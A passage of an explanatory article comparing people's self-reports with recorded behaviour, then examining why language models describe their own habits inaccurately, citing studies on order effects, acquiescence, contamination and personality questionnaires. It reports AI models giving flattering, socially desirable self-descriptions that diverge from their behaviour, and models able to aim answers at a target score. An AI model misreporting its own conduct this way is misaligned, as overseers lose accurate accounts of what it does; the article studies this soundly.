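| Uses facts about the user to shape the answer | 100% | 96% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
| Gives a main conclusion with relevant uncertainty or limitations | 100% | 31% |
| Admits its own mistake when revising after criticism | 96% | 23% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after the first answer | 91% | 16% |
| Gives a result that could be checked, without a visible check | 76% | 60% |
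| Applies the user's requirements in some outputs but not others | 68% | 27% |

Several of the largest gaps concern things a good assistant would do, such as admitting mistakes. In the last two rows, however, models claimed faults more often than the judge found them, so a general tendency to flatter themselves doesn't explain all the errors. Song and colleagues thought of desirability as an explanation only after seeing the results, and they say these comparisons don't establish it.

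Part of the disagreement could come from how the behaviour was recorded. If a model states its assumptions in 41% of runs and leaves them unstated in 40%, a few wrong labels can change which behaviour is most common, and a reasonable answer then scores as a complete miss. The axes also overlap. For example, how often an agent searches the web largely determines when it searches, so one misunderstanding about searching can produce two misses. Still, random labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 96% and 23%.

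The answers also contained little information specific to each model. On average, a model's answers matched its own most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes and that of the other 13 models on 48.7%. The gap was much larger for some models, such as Claude Opus 5, whose answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the axes and the other models' on 31.8%. But Haiku's answers matched the other models' behaviour more often than its own.

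On another measure, the models did worse than random answers. Song and colleagues compared the full distribution of a model's ten answers with the distribution of its behaviour, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.479, while random answers would average 0.581.

This result is less damning than it looks, because a model could answer the questionnaire correctly every time and still get a low similarity score. The questionnaire asked each model for its typical behaviour, but the score measures the overlap between the distribution of its answers and the distribution of its observed behaviour. Suppose a model admits its mistakes in 40% of revisions and responds in each of three other ways in 20%. If it correctly answers all ten times that it usually admits its mistakes, it scores only 0.40. Answers spread evenly over the four options would score 0.85, although they wouldn't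 identify the most common behaviour.

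## How closely people's reports match the records

People's reports of how often they do something usually correlate with records of it at between .2 and .4. Suppose the correlation is .3 and both measures follow a bell curve. If two people are picked at random, the one who reports more of the behaviour will actually do more of it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reports are much more accurate than this for some behaviours and no better than chance for others.

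### One meeting on video

The business students whom Gosling and colleagues filmed had very little time to forget, because they reported their acts as soon as the meeting ended. Four observers coded each student's behaviour. Across all 34 acts, the students' reports had an average correlation of .24 with the observers' combined counts. The observers disagreed a lot about some acts, which lowers the correlation whatever the students know. For the 12 acts with the most reliable counts, the average was .40:

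| Act | Related trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Told a joke to lighten a tense moment | Extraversion | .72 |
| Made a humorous remark | Extraversion | .60 |
| Took charge of things at the meeting | Extraversion | .57 |
| Laughed out loud | Extraversion | .52 |
| Outlined steps the group should follow | Conscientiousness | .45 |
| Pointed out that a bonus differs from a pay rise | Conscientiousness | .45 |
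| Reminded the group of the time limit | Conscientiousness | .41 |
| Offered to accept less money for their own candidate | Agreeableness | .32 |
| Expressed agreement with someone | Agreeableness | .31 |
| Pointed out possible effects on morale | Agreeableness | .08 |
| Interrupted someone else | Agreeableness | .07 |
| Suggested giving every candidate some money | Agreeableness | .03 |

Extraversion means being outgoing and assertive, conscientiousness means being organised and careful, and agreeableness means being considerate and cooperative. An act can be related to a trait by showing its opposite. Interrupting, for example, is related to agreeableness because it is inconsiderate.

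Each correlation in the table comes from at most 54 students, because one group reported on 20 of the acts and another group on the other 14. With 54 students, a correlation of .07 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.2 to .33, so the exact order of the acts means little. The difference between the traits is more convincing, with an average correlation of .61 for the extraversion acts, .44 for conscientiousness and .16 for agreeableness.

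People may remember telling a joke because the whole room reacts. Someone who interrupts may be too absorbed in their own point to notice that the other person hadn't finished. It is harder to explain why students were so inaccurate about whether they had mentioned morale, since doing so is neither embarrassing nor easy to do by accident. Perhaps they thought they were just arguing for their candidate, while the observers heard a point about morale.

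Gosling and colleagues also found an average correlation of .40 between two observers and .19 between a student and one observer. The comparison isn't quite fair to the students, because observers could rewind the tape. But the students' figure is close to the average agreement of .21 between people and someone who observed them, across three studies of single behaviours that Gosling and colleagues reviewed, including their own. The highest figure, .28, came from married people who reported on themselves and their spouses over three months.

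To find out what makes an act easy to report, the researchers correlated the properties of the 34 acts with how well people agreed about them:

| Property of the act | Agreement between two observers | Agreement between student and observer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to observe | .38 | .34 |
| Common | .44 | .35 |
| Socially desirable | .52 | .46 |
| Related to extraversion | .08 | .32 |
| Related to agreeableness | −.27 | −.51 |

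People's reports match the records more closely for common acts, partly because there are few differences between people to detect when almost nobody does something. Desirable acts tended to be common, and the effect of frequency was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for desirability.

The effect of desirability is more surprising. People agree less about undesirable acts, and this effect was at least as large between two observers. The observers had no reason to flatter a stranger on a videotape, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

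### Four ordinary days

Most people think they know their own behaviour better than anyone else does. Vazire and Mehl asked 61 people in Austin, Texas, how accurately people can judge their own behaviour and that of people they know well. On average, respondents rated self-judgements as more accurate for all 25 behaviours, although the difference was negligible for laughing.

Vazire and Mehl tested this belief with 79 students. The students rated how much they did various things compared with the average person, on a scale from 1 to 7. People they had chosen, mostly friends, parents and romantic partners, rated them on the same scale. The students then wore an audio recorder from Friday to Tuesday. It recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes and produced an average of 300 usable snippets per student. Because the students rated themselves first, they had to predict their behaviour over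 those days rather than remember it.

Across 20 behaviours, the students' ratings had an average correlation of .26 with the recordings. The informants' average was also .26. The informants had an advantage, because the researchers pooled the ratings of up to three people, but a single friend still averaged .23. Some of the results were:

| Behaviour | Students' own ratings | Informants' ratings | Average share of snippets |
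|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | .55 | .39 | 16.5% |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 | 14.9% |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 | 4.0% |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 | 0.2% |
| Being with other people | .14 | .36 | 33.5% |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 | 4.1% |
| Talking one-to-one | −.06 | .25 | 9.1% |

Students who said they watched a lot of television generally did. Television appeared in none of the snippets for some students and in 80% for others, so a rough estimate was enough to tell them whether they were above average. One-to-one conversation varied much less, from about 1% to 22%, and it is scattered through the day, so few people would think to add it up.

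The vague comparison with the average person can't fully explain the students' results, because the informants had to make the same comparison and their ratings of one-to-one talk had a correlation of .25 with the same recordings. The informants had also seen much less of the student's life, and some were parents who lived in another town. But this difference between students and informants was only just statistically significant (p = .04), and among 20 such comparisons we would expect about one to look that large by chance. The result for arguing is even less certain, because the average student was recorded arguing in only 0.2% of 300 snippets, which is less than one snippet.

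The evidence that students and informants know different things is stronger across all 20 behaviours together. The informants' ratings significantly improved a prediction based on the students' ratings for 7 behaviours, and the students' ratings improved a prediction based on the informants' for 7, though not the same 7. When Vazire and Mehl used both sets of ratings, the average correlation with the recordings rose to .33. Some of that rise may not carry over to new students, because a formula fitted to two predictors always does at least as well in the same data as one fitted to either alone.

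Four days is also too short to show reliably what someone usually does. A student who watches television every evening might have skipped it because of an exam that week, and her accurate rating of her habits would then not match the recordings. The students were attending summer school and wore the recorder for only about 72% of their waking hours. The researchers excluded sleeping and sport, because the students took the recorder off for them, and reading, because the coders couldn't recognise it by ear. So the students may have known more about their usual behaviour than a correlation of .26 suggests.

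In *This Examined Life*, Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013) measured self-knowledge by how well people's beliefs about their typical behaviour matched audio recordings. Informants described better relationships with people who had more self-knowledge. Self-knowledge might improve relationships, or people in good relationships might learn more about themselves because they hear more honest comments about their behaviour.

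### From one moment to the next

A person may know that he was quieter this morning than last night even if he doesn't know whether he talks more than other people. Sun and Vazire (2019) tested this kind of knowledge in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*. Participants wore the audio recorder for a week and reported four times a day on how they had been behaving and feeling. Observers listened to the recordings and rated the participants' personality as it came across at the time. The comparison covered 248 people and 2,938 observations, about 12 per person.

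People could tell when they were being more or less extraverted and conscientious than usual, and probably also when they were more anxious or upset. There was weaker evidence that they could tell when they were being more or less agreeable.

Self-reports of agreeableness were also particularly inaccurate in the filmed meeting. In both studies people reported soon after the behaviour, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main reason. The observers might have been wrong, since someone listening to a recording can't detect a kind smile or a rude remark that a person decided not to make. This explanation is less convincing for the meeting, where observers could see the students and coded the five agreeableness acts in the table reliably. The students' reports of three of those acts still barely matched the observers' coding. Sun and Vazire suggest that people may have some of their problems with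 others because they don't know how agreeable they are being.

### Hours on a phone

The audio studies mostly measured accuracy. Studies of how long people spend on something can also measure bias.

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined studies that had both asked people about their use of digital media and logged it. Across 66 comparisons, the average correlation between reported and logged use was .38. The results varied much more than chance would explain. From the variation they report, I estimate that the true correlation in most studies would lie between about .2 and .55. They looked for the cause, but found no significant difference between phones and social media, or between questions about how long people used something and how often.

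The average report was within 5% of the average log in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in the other 23. Because the errors went in both directions, researchers couldn't correct them by scaling every answer down, as they could if people always claimed a third too much.

Parry and colleagues also looked at questionnaires about problematic use, which researchers sometimes treat as a measure of use itself. These had a correlation of only .25 with the logs, so they are a poor way to find out how much people use their phones. That is not necessarily a fault in the questionnaires, since a person may spend six hours a day on a phone for work without any problem, or spend only one hour and be unable to stop.

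In newer work, Griffiths and colleagues got better results by simply asking people how often they had used TikTok in the past month, with answers from "never" to "constantly". The answers had a rank correlation of .55 with the number of videos the app had delivered, .65 with the number of sessions and .47 with the number of sessions longer than an hour. A rank correlation compares only the order of people on each measure, not how far apart they are.

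People who gave the same answer could have very different records. Of those who said they used TikTok "sometimes", one had received 99 videos in the month and another 19,526. The second person had received more videos than anyone else in the study, including everyone who answered "constantly".

It isn't clear that ratings in words are better than estimates of time. Griffiths and colleagues think they may be, because people don't have to reconstruct and add up many short sessions. They cite one study that found correlations of .36 to .58 between such ratings and logged use of three apps, and others that found correlations of .04 and .38 for estimates of hours, but these studies used different people and different logs. Parry and colleagues found no significant difference between rating scales and single estimates, though only 6 of their 66 comparisons used scales. When Stone and colleagues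 asked the same people for both, the two did about equally well in most cases.

Irmer and Schmiedek's study of three apps also compared each person's ratings with their recorded use from day to day. These correlations were far higher, at .95 for Instagram, .93 for TikTok and .77 for YouTube. People apparently knew very well on which days they had used an app more. Days when they didn't open the app at all may have raised the correlations, because those are easy to report.

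### Hours in a chair

*A comparison of self-reported and device measured sedentary behaviour in adults* (Prince, Cardilli and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 185 studies that compared people's reports of their sedentary time with measurements from a device, usually a motion sensor. The average correlation was .32, but individual results ranged from −.19 to .87.

On average, people reported 105 fewer sedentary minutes a day than the device recorded. Within individual studies, the discrepancies could reach about six hours a day. The average error depended heavily on how researchers asked:

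| Type of report | Average error (minutes a day) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One question | −160 | −190 to −129 |
| Several questions, added together | −11 | −51 to 29 |
| Diary or log | −49 | −113 to 15 |
| Momentary reports | −52 | −252 to 149 |

The confidence interval is the range in which the true average error plausibly lies. For momentary reports, it is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from the average.

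When people are asked several questions about their sitting, their answers add up to nearly the right total on average, but there are errors in both directions. One such questionnaire, the Sedentary Behaviour Questionnaire, was only 6 minutes too low on average. Of the nine comparisons behind that figure, four found that people reported significantly too little and three that they reported significantly too much. A list that mentions television, driving and meals can remind people of sitting they would otherwise forget, but it can also make them count the same hour twice, for example if they eat dinner in front of the television.

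Reports also seemed to match the records more closely when they covered shorter periods. They were too low by an average of 5 minutes for the previous day, 134 minutes for the past week and 204 minutes for the past month. However, most of the studies didn't assign people to different periods at random, and questionnaires that ask about a longer period may differ in other ways, such as how many questions they contain.

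Some of the disagreement comes from the devices. Many accelerometers classify people as sedentary when they move very little, so they can misclassify standing still as sitting. Sensors that detect the angle of the thigh do this less often. In diaries and multi-question surveys, people reported an average of 62 minutes less sitting than accelerometers recorded, but 23 minutes more than thigh sensors recorded. When asked a single question, people reported far less sitting than either kind of device recorded.

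People's answers were fairly consistent when researchers asked again, with an average reliability of .66. People seem to make much the same errors each time, so inconsistency explains only a little of the low correlation with the devices. Perfectly reliable answers would have raised the average correlation from .32 to about .39.

If forgetting caused most of these errors, people should be able to report the last five minutes almost perfectly. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, analysed reports from 315 American adults who wore a thigh sensor for a week. The design matches that of Stone and colleagues, and the two papers probably share many participants, so this isn't independent confirmation. But Toledo and colleagues matched each report to the sensor data for exactly the same five minutes or two hours, whereas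 Stone and colleagues scaled the reports up to a whole week. The averages, converted to minutes per hour, were:

| Behaviour and reporting period | Sensor | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting or lying, last five minutes | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Sitting or lying, last two hours | 39.6 | 33.1 |
| Active, last five minutes | 5.7 | 25.3 |
| Active, last two hours | 6.1 | 19.0 |

The five-minute reports of sitting were fairly close to the sensor readings, but the reports of activity were more than four times the readings. Reported sitting and activity added up to 61 minutes an hour, even without standing, so some people apparently counted the same minutes twice.

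Over a 16-hour day, the five-minute reports would overstate activity by more than five hours. The standard deviation between people in recorded activity was only about 42 minutes a day, so the average error was much larger than the differences a researcher would usually want to detect. In Stone and colleagues' analysis, momentary reports also tracked the sensor less well for activity than for sitting.

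The sensor's narrower definition of activity probably explains part of the gap, and it would affect a report about the last five minutes as much as one about last month.

### Telling flattery from forgetting

Favourable distortion means over-reporting what looks good and under-reporting what looks bad. Gosling and colleagues found some of it in the filmed meeting. For the average desirable act, 57% of students reported doing it more often than the observers had counted, 24% reported doing it less often, and 19% matched the count exactly.

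To see which acts people exaggerated, the researchers predicted the average report for each act from its average count, then checked which acts had higher reports than predicted. Desirable acts and acts that were hard to observe tended to have higher reports. Together, the count, desirability and ease of observation explained about 60% of the differences between acts in how often students reported them. The excess for hard-to-observe acts may not be exaggeration, because observers may miss acts such as pretending to cooperate in order to get one's way.

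Forgetting should normally lower all reports, while flattery should raise some and lower others. Suppose a student settled four disputes and interrupted four times. If she forgets one in four acts, and also adds one good act and removes one bad act to look better, her reports would be:

| What affects her reports | Settled a dispute | Interrupted someone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Forgetting | 3 | 3 |
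| Flattery | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 2 |

When forgetting and flattery both affect her answers, her report of how often she settled disputes is exactly right because the two errors cancel. A researcher who asked only about that act would conclude that she had neither forgotten nor exaggerated anything. The researcher could detect the flattery only by comparing her reports of a good act and a bad act that she performed equally often.

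Even this comparison can mislead. If she remembers everything she noticed but didn't notice two of her interruptions, she will also report 4 and 2, without any wish to look good. Or she may sincerely think of herself as a peacemaker and fill gaps in her memory to fit that view.

Showing people what they did is another way to test for forgetting. Robins and John used the same group task and had participants rate their own performance, either from memory or after watching themselves on video. Those who watched the video agreed with the observers no more than those who relied on memory. If forgetting were the main problem, the video should have helped. But rating how well you performed leaves more room for opinion than counting interruptions, and people can watch themselves perform badly and still think they did well.

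A third approach is to look at who exaggerates. Gosling and colleagues gave the students a narcissism questionnaire, and the scores correlated .27 with how much the students distorted their reports in their own favour. Narcissistic students were especially likely to exaggerate how often they took charge or changed someone's mind. Poor memory wouldn't produce this pattern, but narcissism accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how much students distorted their reports.

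Friends and parents can also rate people too kindly. In Vazire and Mehl's study, the midpoint of the scale, 4, meant "about average". The students' mean ratings were 5.4 for laughing and 3.2 for arguing when they rated themselves, and 5.2 and 3.4 when informants rated them. Both groups thought the students laughed more and argued less than the average person, by similar amounts. The students had chosen their informants, who may have wanted them to look good. Both groups may also have underestimated how much the average person laughs.

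A wish to look good doesn't fully explain the errors in people's reports of time either. People report too little sitting and too much activity, as they might if they wanted to look healthy. But Prince and colleagues found that people overreported their sitting at work by about 38 minutes a day. Perhaps they didn't mind admitting to that, or wanted to look hard-working. People underreported their phone use as often as they overreported it. Toledo and colleagues found that people exaggerated their activity more over five minutes than over two hours, though they had no obvious reason to care more about looking active over the shorter period.

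### When a ranking is enough

The usual defence of self-report is that researchers often need only to rank people, and the ranking stays the same if everyone underreports their sitting by two hours.

How well reports can stand in for records depends on how strongly the two correlate. Suppose the true correlation between hours on a phone and poor sleep is .30. If reports of phone use correlate with real use at .38, and their errors are unrelated to sleep, a researcher using the reports should find a correlation of about .30 × .38 = .11. An 80% chance of detecting the link would take about 85 participants with logs and about 600 with reports. Self-reports are so much cheaper that they can still be worth using, but the researcher would think the link much weaker than it is. Prince and colleagues cite similar evidence from real research, in which sedentary time is more strongly associated with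 mortality when a device measures it than when people report it.

The calculation no longer holds if the errors are related to the outcome. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study in which people with more depressive symptoms were less accurate about their social media use. If the more depressed people also tended to overestimate it, a survey could show a link between heavy use and depression even if there were none. Griffiths and colleagues looked for a similar problem with eating disorders and didn't find one, but their sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

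Researchers can improve the ranking by adding up several related acts. Gosling and colleagues point out that their low correlations are for single acts, and that totals over many acts would give considerably higher ones. Researchers can also ask people who know the participants, as Vazire and Mehl did.

Rankings and rough categories are least useful when the amount itself matters. A doctor who worries about patients watching thousands of videos a month learns little from the answer "sometimes", because people who watched 99 and 19,526 videos both gave it. Griffiths and colleagues think the question is better suited to large surveys in which social media use is a background factor, or to following the same person over time, as long as that person keeps using the word in the same way.

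An error that stays the same cancels out when people are compared with themselves, so a woman who always reports two hours too much activity will still report an increase correctly. But the error can change. Among Toledo and colleagues' participants who reported on two-hour periods, the average exaggeration of activity fell from 15.2 minutes an hour on the first day to 11.9 on the fourth, then rose to 13.6 by the seventh, while recorded activity stayed about the same. Over a 16-hour day, the initial fall would look like a loss of about 52 minutes of activity, which could have hidden a real improvement if these people had started an exercise programme that week. The five-minute reports exaggerated activity more, but the exaggeration showed no clear change during the week, so they might have detected the improvement better.

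## What a language model draws on when it describes itself

The people in all these studies had at least been present for the behaviour they reported. A language model has no past conversations to look back on. If someone asks it "Do you usually ask for clarification?", it will still probably give a fluent answer, such as "Yes, if a request is ambiguous, I check before I start."

When a language model answers a question about itself, it calculates the probabilities for each small piece of the answer in a separate step, called a forward pass. Each forward pass depends on the text so far and on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. No step looks up what the model did in other conversations, so the answer can draw only on the weights and the text so far.

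### What training leaves in the weights

The text used in the first stage of training includes manuals for AI assistants, news about them, complaints from users and science fiction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest in *Strangers to Themselves* that models learn a shared picture of how AI assistants behave from such text, and base their answers about themselves on it. Much of the text must be about other models, since nobody can describe how a model behaves before it exists.

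In later training, developers reward some replies over others. Training may reward a model for saying "I check before I start", because that is an attractive thing for an assistant to say. In a different conversation, it may also reward the model for getting on with a vague task without asking anything. The description and the behaviour are rewarded separately, so they may not match. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, proposes this as one reason for such mismatches, but did not test it by changing how a model was trained. A developer could reward accurate self-descriptions instead, but would first have to measure the behaviour.

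### What the text in front of the model adds

A company that builds an app on a model usually puts instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. An instruction such as "Ask at most one question before starting" can change both how the model behaves and how it describes that behaviour. The description may then be right because the model has read the instruction.

A model can keep repeating an instruction after it has stopped following it closely. In an experiment reported in *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters through long conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the self-reports of models playing the most intense characters rose by 0.20 points, while observers' ratings of how strongly they showed the character fell by 3.50. For moderate characters, the self-reports didn't change and the observers' ratings fell by 2.40.

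Earlier answers in the same conversation also affect how a model describes itself. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires one question at a time, in 250 random orders. The models could see their previous answers, and the researchers turned off random sampling of text, so differences between runs had to come mainly from the order. Even in models with over 400 billion weights, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

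Seeing its earlier answers can make a model more or less consistent. Tosato and colleagues found that including the earlier conversation in a questionnaire made the 19 smaller models more variable and the four largest less variable. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found that, across seven models, it made answers more consistent. A model that has just described itself as careful may simply give further answers that match, so this consistency is weak evidence that the description is true.

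Finally, some products save notes from past conversations or let the model search them, which could give it a record to answer from. Blandfort and Pawar think a system that searched a record of its own behaviour could describe itself accurately. But an ordinary memory tool may not be enough. If it stores facts about the user, such as allergies, it won't show how often the model asks questions. And if the model searches old chats for "clarification", it will find the ones in which someone mentioned clarification, which are unlikely to be representative of all its chats.

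### Why this isn't forgetting

A language model without a log keeps no memory of its past conversations, because using a model normally leaves its weights unchanged. The company may store the text, but the model can't consult it unless someone supplies it. A runner who can't say how often she ran last month usually still has some memory of her runs, and a good cue may help her recall one. But if a user asks the model to think back to last Tuesday, it has no memory to recover, and the cue may only prompt it to write a plausible story about that day.

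Some of a model's past behaviour affects its weights. During later training, the model produces practice replies, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. This changes what the model tends to do without necessarily leaving any account of what it did, much as a person can have a habit formed by practice they can't recall.

### One reply and a rate across many

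If a user writes "Book me a table for Friday," the model must either ask how many people are coming or go ahead without asking. The calculation that produces its reply therefore contains information about which the model will do, and further training might teach it to report that information.

The question "Do you usually ask?" is about thousands of such calculations, each made separately. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that no single forward pass represents the rate of asking across them. The rate exists only in the sense that the weights would produce it if someone sent the model all those requests. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula gives a result for each row, and finding the average requires running it on every row.

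The average also depends on which rows are there. Imagine a model that asks for clarification in 90% of bookings, 20% of programming tasks and 2% of factual questions:

| App | Bookings | Programming tasks | Factual questions | Requests in which the model asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 200 | 300 | 500 | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Travel assistant | 500 | 300 | 200 | 514 of 1,000 (51%) |

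The same model usually asks in one app and usually doesn't in the other. To say what it usually does, a model would need to know what people send it as well as how it handles each kind of request. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the word "usually", and a researcher can reduce it by asking about a specific kind of request.

Blandfort and Pawar think the hypothesis fits the results of their attempts to train self-knowledge into models, which a later section describes. This is an interpretation, because they compared the models' answers with their behaviour and didn't look for the rate inside the models' calculations. Training could in principle have left a summary of a model's tendencies in its weights, much as people seem to know they are punctual without recalling any particular occasion. Blandfort and Pawar leave open whether a model could draw on its internal states to describe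 its behaviour across situations.

### How the order and wording of a question change the answer

A questionnaire can distort a model's answer whatever the answer is based on. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on questions from an international values survey, in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine favoured whichever option came last. *QSTN* (2025) reports that the small model Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option over 20 times more often when it came last than when it came first. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale.

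Some newer models seem less affected by the order of options. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, though it asked models for verdicts on questions, not for descriptions of themselves. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the last option by up to 23.3 percentage points in yes/no questions, but the first by 15.8 points when it restated its verdict freely. *GYROval* (2026), reviewing this research, concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is disputed.

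Researchers can present the answer options in every order and average the answers. This cancels the bias from option order but adds no information about the model's behaviour. If a model always picks the last of two options, the average will be 50% however often it asks for clarification.

The way questions are asked also affects how a model describes itself. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that the same model scored very differently when the same personality questions were asked in three equivalent ways. More recently, Contreras measured 12 tendencies in 25 models, using both direct statements and short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so noise may have hidden a weak relationship, but a researcher who switched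 formats would have reached quite different conclusions about, for example, which models were the most cautious.

### Whether models agree with whatever a question states

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts. In a neutral version, the model might choose between "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. In another version, the question was "Is this clause valid?" A model with the human bias would say "yes" more often than it had chosen "valid". In English, all five models instead gave more answers equivalent to "no" in the yes/no version, with increases of between 31% and 203%. For Llama-3.1-8B, these rose from 14% of answers to 41%.

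I don't think Braun's counts support his conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. He also asked questions of the form "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. Llama-3.1-8B had chosen the equivalent option 86% of the time in the neutral version. If it were consistent, it would have said "no" equally often here, but it did so only 41% of the time. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. Perhaps the models tend to reject the statement in the question, or make mistakes with the double negative.

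*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". The questions weren't about the models themselves, but these biases are a good reason to ask a model both "Do you usually ask for clarification?" and "Do you usually start without asking?"

### Favourable answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognise a personality survey from five questions with over 90% accuracy. Models also gave more socially desirable answers when told they were taking such a survey.

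Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether a different question format would reduce the bias towards desirable answers. Nine models played 50 invented people and completed a personality questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, the second set of answers was significantly more desirable in all 45 comparisons (five traits for each of nine models). The researchers then paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, and asked the models which described the person more accurately. Only 4 of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant shift, but the scores became somewhat less accurate measures of the invented people's traits.

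A researcher might offer a choice between "I check what the user wants before starting" and "I give the user something useful straight away". Both sound good, so a bias towards flattering answers wouldn't determine the choice.

Okada and colleagues told the models to make a good impression, so their results don't show how much models flatter themselves without that instruction. Blandfort and Pawar's results give some idea. On six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general.

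### Questionnaires that models have already seen

Published questionnaires and their scoring rules are easy to find online, so they may be in a model's training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires. When the researchers hid the key word of an item, as in "I see myself as someone who is ___", GPT-5 supplied the exact word 79% of the time, compared with 39% for the average model.

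Models also scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 when matching items to the traits they measure, where guessing among five traits would give about 0.2. But a model could do this without having seen the questionnaire, because anyone who knows what "talkative" means can guess that it measures extraversion. Han and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce items given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. The average similarity to the real text was 0.31, about the same as the 0.32 that a plain definition of the trait would have scored. So there is good evidence that GPT-5 had learned the items, but much less that the average model had.

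The researchers then asked models to choose answers that would produce a given score. On a five-point scale, the models missed by 0.45 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers. This shows that models can aim for a score, but not that they do so when they describe themselves. Writing new questions prevents a model from relying on a memorised item, though it may still answer from a general idea of how an assistant should behave.

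### How much of the human account applies

People use beliefs to fill the gaps between remembered events. A model without a log has no remembered events, so its whole answer has to come from the text it is given and its beliefs, in the loose sense of whatever training has left in the weights. Like people, models are sensitive to the format of a question and tend to give favourable answers, but the causes may differ. A person may flatter himself because he wants the researcher to like him. Training that rewarded favourable self-descriptions would be enough to make a model give them, whether or not it wants anything.

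Explanations of self-report error that depend on memory for past events don't apply to a language model that doesn't store its conversations. It can't misdate them, and asking about the past hour instead of the past month doesn't reduce forgetting. The current conversation is an exception, because its text is still available to the model. Gosling and colleagues' students couldn't accurately report how often they had interrupted people in a meeting that had just ended, but a model can count the clarifying questions it has asked so far in the text. However, one conversation is weak evidence of what the model usually does.

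## Questionnaires given to language models, compared with their behaviour

A model that keeps no memory of its conversations could still describe itself correctly if training had left a summary of its tendencies in its weights. To test this, researchers have given models long questionnaires, often the ones psychologists use with people, and compared the answers with what the models do. Most have found a poor match. In AgentHabit, for example, models picked their own most common behaviour on only 50.9% of the questions.

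### Human traits and five tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models two questionnaires written for people. One measures the Big Five personality traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to new ideas, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The other measures self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The models then did five tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

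| Task | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Willingness to take risks |
| Social bias | Matches words for two social groups, such as typically Black and White names, with words such as "good" and "bad" | How unevenly it matches them |
| Calibration | Answers factual questions and says how confident it is | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy |
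| Self-consistency | Reviews its answers and states its confidence again | Whether its confidence has changed |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switches to the user's side |

Research on people has linked certain traits to certain behaviour. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less. Han and colleagues checked whether the models' traits and behaviour were related in the same directions. About 24% of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

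Larger models matched the human pattern somewhat more often. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 43% to 50% of all the relationships, significant or not, had the same direction as in people. The figure was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, and one model in a test of 12 may stand out by luck.

Even so, the models' self-descriptions were fairly steady. Training them as assistants had reduced the variation in their Big Five scores by 40% and made them describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Prompts could also easily change these descriptions. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but their sycophancy hardly changed.

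However, this design is a weak test of whether models know their own habits, because it compares each model only with itself. Each model answered 27 times, three times under each combination of three general instructions and three settings for how random its text is. The analysis tests whether a model took more risks under the settings where it called itself a little more extraverted. A model that always behaved the same way and always described itself correctly would show no relationship, because neither its answers nor its behaviour would vary.

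*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points to a related difficulty. Nobody has settled whether a model should count as one individual or as a population. If it is one individual, 27 runs are 27 measurements of the same individual, and the interesting comparison is with other models.

Han and colleagues also judged the models by whether they resembled people. A model might accurately describe itself as both extraverted and cautious with money, even though that combination does not fit the human pattern.

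### Asking about one specific act

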